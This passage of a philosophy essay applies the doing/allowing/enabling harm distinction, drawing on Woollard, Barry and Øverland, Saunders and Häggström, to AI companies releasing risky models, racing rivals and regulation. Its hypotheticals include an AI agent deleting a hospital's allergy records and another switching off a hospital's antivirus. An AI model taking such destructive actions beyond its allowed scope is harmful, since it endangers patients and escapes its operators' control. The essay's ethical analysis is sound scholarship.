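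They don't conclude that switching it off is wrong. They think it would be absurd if people could never withdraw aid they had been free not to give. This argument is convincing for a patient who would have died anyway. It is less convincing for a hospital that dismissed its night-shift radiologists when it bought the model, because its patients are now worse off than if the company had never offered it. The company should at least give the hospital time to hire new radiologists.

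### A category between doing and allowing

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we should stop trying to fit these cases into two categories. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their account with a runaway cart. If Sue pushes the cart and it hits Bill, she does harm, because she is involved through something she did and an unbroken causal process connects her push to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, neither condition holds, and she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, only the first condition holds, because no complete causal process connects her to Bill's injury.

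Barry and Øverland call this last case enabling harm. Foot treats enabling as a kind of allowing, but they don't. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

Some experimental evidence supports treating enabling harm as a third category. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested how people classify variations on the cart case, and who they think should compensate the victim, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. Participants treated enabling more like doing harm when the agent was culpable, and more like allowing harm when the agent was innocent. If people judge companies this way, they will expect a company that ignored its own safety tests to pay a poisoner's victims far more than one that tested its model carefully. These results show how people assign responsibility, but they don't establish that people assign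 it correctly.

Misuse seems to belong in this category, because the company published the model and the poisoner's decision came between that and the death. But the definition doesn't clearly include it. Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process mainly in terms of physical energy. Woollard points out that this doesn't easily cover donating online or passing a law. A chatbot's answer is no easier to describe that way. Woollard prefers to speak of an intact sequence, but then we need to know whether another person's free choice breaks it.

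Woollard also argues that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm rather than merely enabling it. If Victor's own car is shielding him from a boulder and Bob drives it away, she thinks Bob harms Victor, because people can normally expect others to leave their property alone. By the same reasoning, an AI agent would do harm if it turned off a hospital's own antivirus software and a virus that was already circulating got in.

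Barry and Øverland's book, *Responding to Global Poverty*, tries to explain the three categories by the costs that agents impose on others. According to one review, this explanation may be circular, because working out who imposed a cost already depends on how each person was causally involved.

### Harm done by a machine

The hospital's file-tidying agent raises a further difficulty because the company did not delete the records itself. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses this difficulty for driverless cars. A lightning strike violates nobody's rights. But if a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we say the driver ran the pedestrian over, even though the driver did nothing at that moment. We treat the car almost as part of the driver's body.

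Quinn thought we do harm through an object if we control it and want it to do what it does. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it runs over someone, but lets it continue because it is taking him to rescue five people. Woollard thinks this test counts some cases of allowing harm as doing harm, and misses some cases of doing harm. Someone who could stop a rolling log, but lets it hit his enemy because he wants the enemy hurt, only allows the harm. The frightened driver does harm without wanting to.

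Nobody is related to a driverless car in quite the way a driver is to an ordinary one, so Woollard concludes that society may have to decide by convention who counts as doing what the car does. Some conventions would still be unacceptable. If a driverless car is rushing a patient to hospital and a pedestrian is trapped in the road, the car must stop, even if the patient will die. This would be hard to explain under a convention that nobody does harm when the car drives on.

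She also argues that allowing harm is harder to justify for a machine than for a person. People are often permitted to refuse to risk their bodies for strangers, because their bodies belong to them. An empty driverless car has no such claim, and its programmers have to decide how it will behave anyway. It may therefore be reasonable to require empty cars to prevent accidents that a human driver could refuse to prevent.

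Both arguments seem to extend to other AI systems, although Woollard mainly discusses cars. A company that runs an agent on its own servers, and can stop it at any time, is more like a driver than like someone watching a thunderstorm. A company that has published a model's weights can't stop the copies, but this is a poor excuse, because a driver who jumps out of a moving car is still responsible for what it hits. And a chatbot that could warn a user about a dangerous mixture of drugs gives up nothing by warning them, so the company has little reason to let it stay silent.

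Sometimes a company discovers a danger only after release. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Jason Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn the victim even if that means failing to save five other people from drowning. But the poisoner may not drive over someone to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Failing to undo your own harmful act therefore seems worse than allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. If so, a company that learns its agent is about to hurt someone has a stronger duty to switch it off than an outsider who could also do so.

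Ingmar Persson finds this concern with one's own wrongdoing self-indulgent. He asks, as many consequentialists would, why we should not care equally about violations no matter who commits them.

### A torturer with a replacement

Companies often say that a rival would release a similar model if they held back. Howard-Snyder's torturer, Franz, could have said the same of his colleague Hans, who was ready to take over, but Franz still killed the prisoner. Hans's readiness matters when we compare the outcomes of Franz's options, but it doesn't mean that Franz merely allowed the death. Similarly, a rival's readiness doesn't turn a company's harmful act into an omission. If the company's agent deletes the allergy records, the company can't say it merely let the patient die, even if a rival's agent would have deleted them too.

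An act-consequentialist would say that refusing is no better than torturing if Franz's refusal would change nothing. In practice, Hans might fall ill, or Franz's refusal might encourage others to refuse, but most people would condemn Franz for torturing without checking such facts.

Replacement is also a problem for Barry and Øverland. They think enabling matters because it results in harm to someone, but they make an exception for harm that would have occurred anyway, so they need another reason to avoid conduct that makes no apparent difference. According to *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), their reason is that the agent may turn out to be part of what actually causes the harm. For example, if ten companies publish similar models and a poisoner picks one at random, each company has a one in ten chance of having supplied the recipe.

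Companies usually make a stronger claim, that their model would be *safer* than the rival's. Suppose Franz would cause the prisoner less pain than Hans would. If the prisoner begs Franz to take Hans's place, even someone who believes strongly in rights might allow it, because people can waive their rights. Taking Hans's place is much harder to justify if nobody has asked the prisoner.

A large enough difference in harm might also justify releasing the model. Suppose again that someone counts each death they cause as equal to k deaths they allow. In the earlier example, the company's model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's had about a 2.9% chance, after accounting for the possibility that the rival would not release it. If we consider only the catastrophe, anyone whose k is above 1.44 should refuse to release the company's model, even if releasing it would certainly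 stop the rival.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. McMahan himself finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost. This doubt grows stronger as the number of extra lives lost increases. A company that refuses to release a model, and so lets a rival cause a far worse disaster, needs a better reason than wanting to avoid causing harm itself.

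### The dispute over AI developers

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction. He thinks this is the right attitude when a failure would be impossible to recover from. He argues that companies should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be.

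Saunders's tenfold standard is much stricter than maximizing. In the earlier example, a maximizer with no rival and no better option would release the model whenever the chance of catastrophe was below 1%. Under Saunders's standard, the chance would have to be no more than 0.1%.

Saunders's reasons are mostly about uncertainty, though he might seem to be showing omission bias. People who build a dangerous technology tend to misjudge it, and he wants rules that limit the damage when they are wrong. He compares his approach to rule consequentialism. The same reasons would sometimes favour acting, for example by switching off a dangerous system that was already running and might soon do irreversible damage.

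He also responds to companies that say they must stay ahead of a worse competitor. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it helps you win. He says anyone who races should decide in advance when they would stop, check how close the competitor really is, and seriously try to negotiate. If they never try because they believe negotiation is hopeless, that belief is self-fulfilling.

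Others reject racing to build such systems at all. In an online argument about Anthropic, one participant said that no one should ever build technology that is likely to kill people. They argued that you can't murder Bob just because several other people already plan to, even if your attempt is less likely to succeed. Another participant answered that everyone might die even if Anthropic did nothing, so they thought the distinction between acts and omissions did not apply. They compared this to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The first participant replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

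The distinction between doing and allowing harm can still matter when every option is dangerous. Someone will die whatever the mountain rescuer does, yet most people think she must not push the boulder onto Charlie. The surgeon's case differs because the patient faces both the danger of the operation and the danger of going without it, whereas Charlie gains nothing from being crushed. Similarly, a rival's model would threaten the same people as Anthropic's. That makes a release easier to justify than a murder, provided it reduces the danger to them, but it doesn't resolve the point about consent.

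The two participants disagreed less about a company with no rivals. The one who defended taking part in the race thought a company would be highly reckless to push ahead if it were the only one that could cause extinction.

#### Rules that delay a cure

People also disagree about whether regulators do harm when they slow AI down. Suppose a new rule delays a cure for cancer by a year, and some patients die in the meantime. Some think the regulators have harmed those patients. Others compare the regulators to a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. The patients' families could sue a factory whose fumes had caused the cancer, but they could not sue the scientist.

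The obvious reply is that regulators do more than decline to help, because they stop someone else from helping, like a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. This resembles what Matthew Hanser calls preventing people from being saved. Hanser thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but that it is worse when the person blocking the resources victims need doesn't own those resources. The company, not the regulators, owns the model, so the comparison with a retired scientist is too generous to the regulators.

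But the gunman comparison is unfair to the regulators, because the surgeon was not endangering anyone else. If the company's model puts strangers at risk, the regulators are also protecting them from the company. Calling the delay "harm" therefore doesn't show that the rule is wrong. The patients' deaths count against the rule, but critics still have to show that its drawbacks outweigh the protection it provides.

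### Taking risks with other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver asks whether you want him to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

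GPT-5 has since come out without catastrophe, but the risk may still have been unacceptable. We also can't judge each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for advanced AI. Häggström points out that if companies treated this as the limit for every new model, the risks would add up. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of having survived would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

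AI companies can fairly reply that a model may bring far greater benefits than saving someone five minutes. They can also say that no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. Häggström accepts both points. He cites Sven-Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto is not really informed consent, and concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for democratic consent, from people who understand the risks and can vote on them.

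He is less sympathetic to the reply that someone else will build the technology anyway. He writes that this may explain what the companies do, but it doesn't automatically excuse it. To test this, suppose we change his example so that if the first driver refuses to jump the gap, a second, worse driver will take the wheel and jump it with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The passengers might well prefer the first driver to jump. But the first driver still has time to ask them, and he should not assume their consent just because the second driver wouldn't ask either.

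### Verdicts with and without a rival

In the table, a believer in constraints is someone who thinks doing harm is usually wrong, even when it would lead to a better outcome. In every row except the third, the release would put people in serious danger without their consent, which the believer counts as doing harm or something close to it.

| Situation | Maximizer | Believer in constraints | Do they agree? |
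|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, and release would do more harm than good | Release is wrong | Release is wrong | Yes |
| No rival, and release would be slightly better than every other option | Release is obligatory | Release is wrong | No |
| No rival, and a safe model would save many lives at little cost to the company | Withholding is wrong | Withholding is usually wrong, because the rescue is easy | Mostly |
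| A rival will release whatever the company does, and a second model would do more harm than good | Release is wrong | Release is wrong | Yes |
| A rival would release an identical model at the same time if the company held back | Release is permissible if no third option is better, because the outcomes are equally good | Release is wrong, as it was wrong for Franz to torture the prisoner | No |
| Release would stop a slightly more dangerous rival, and no other option would be better | Release is obligatory | Release is wrong unless the people at risk accept it | No |
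| Release is the only way to prevent a far greater catastrophe | Release is obligatory | Release is permissible if the constraint has exceptions | Often, at least that release is permissible |
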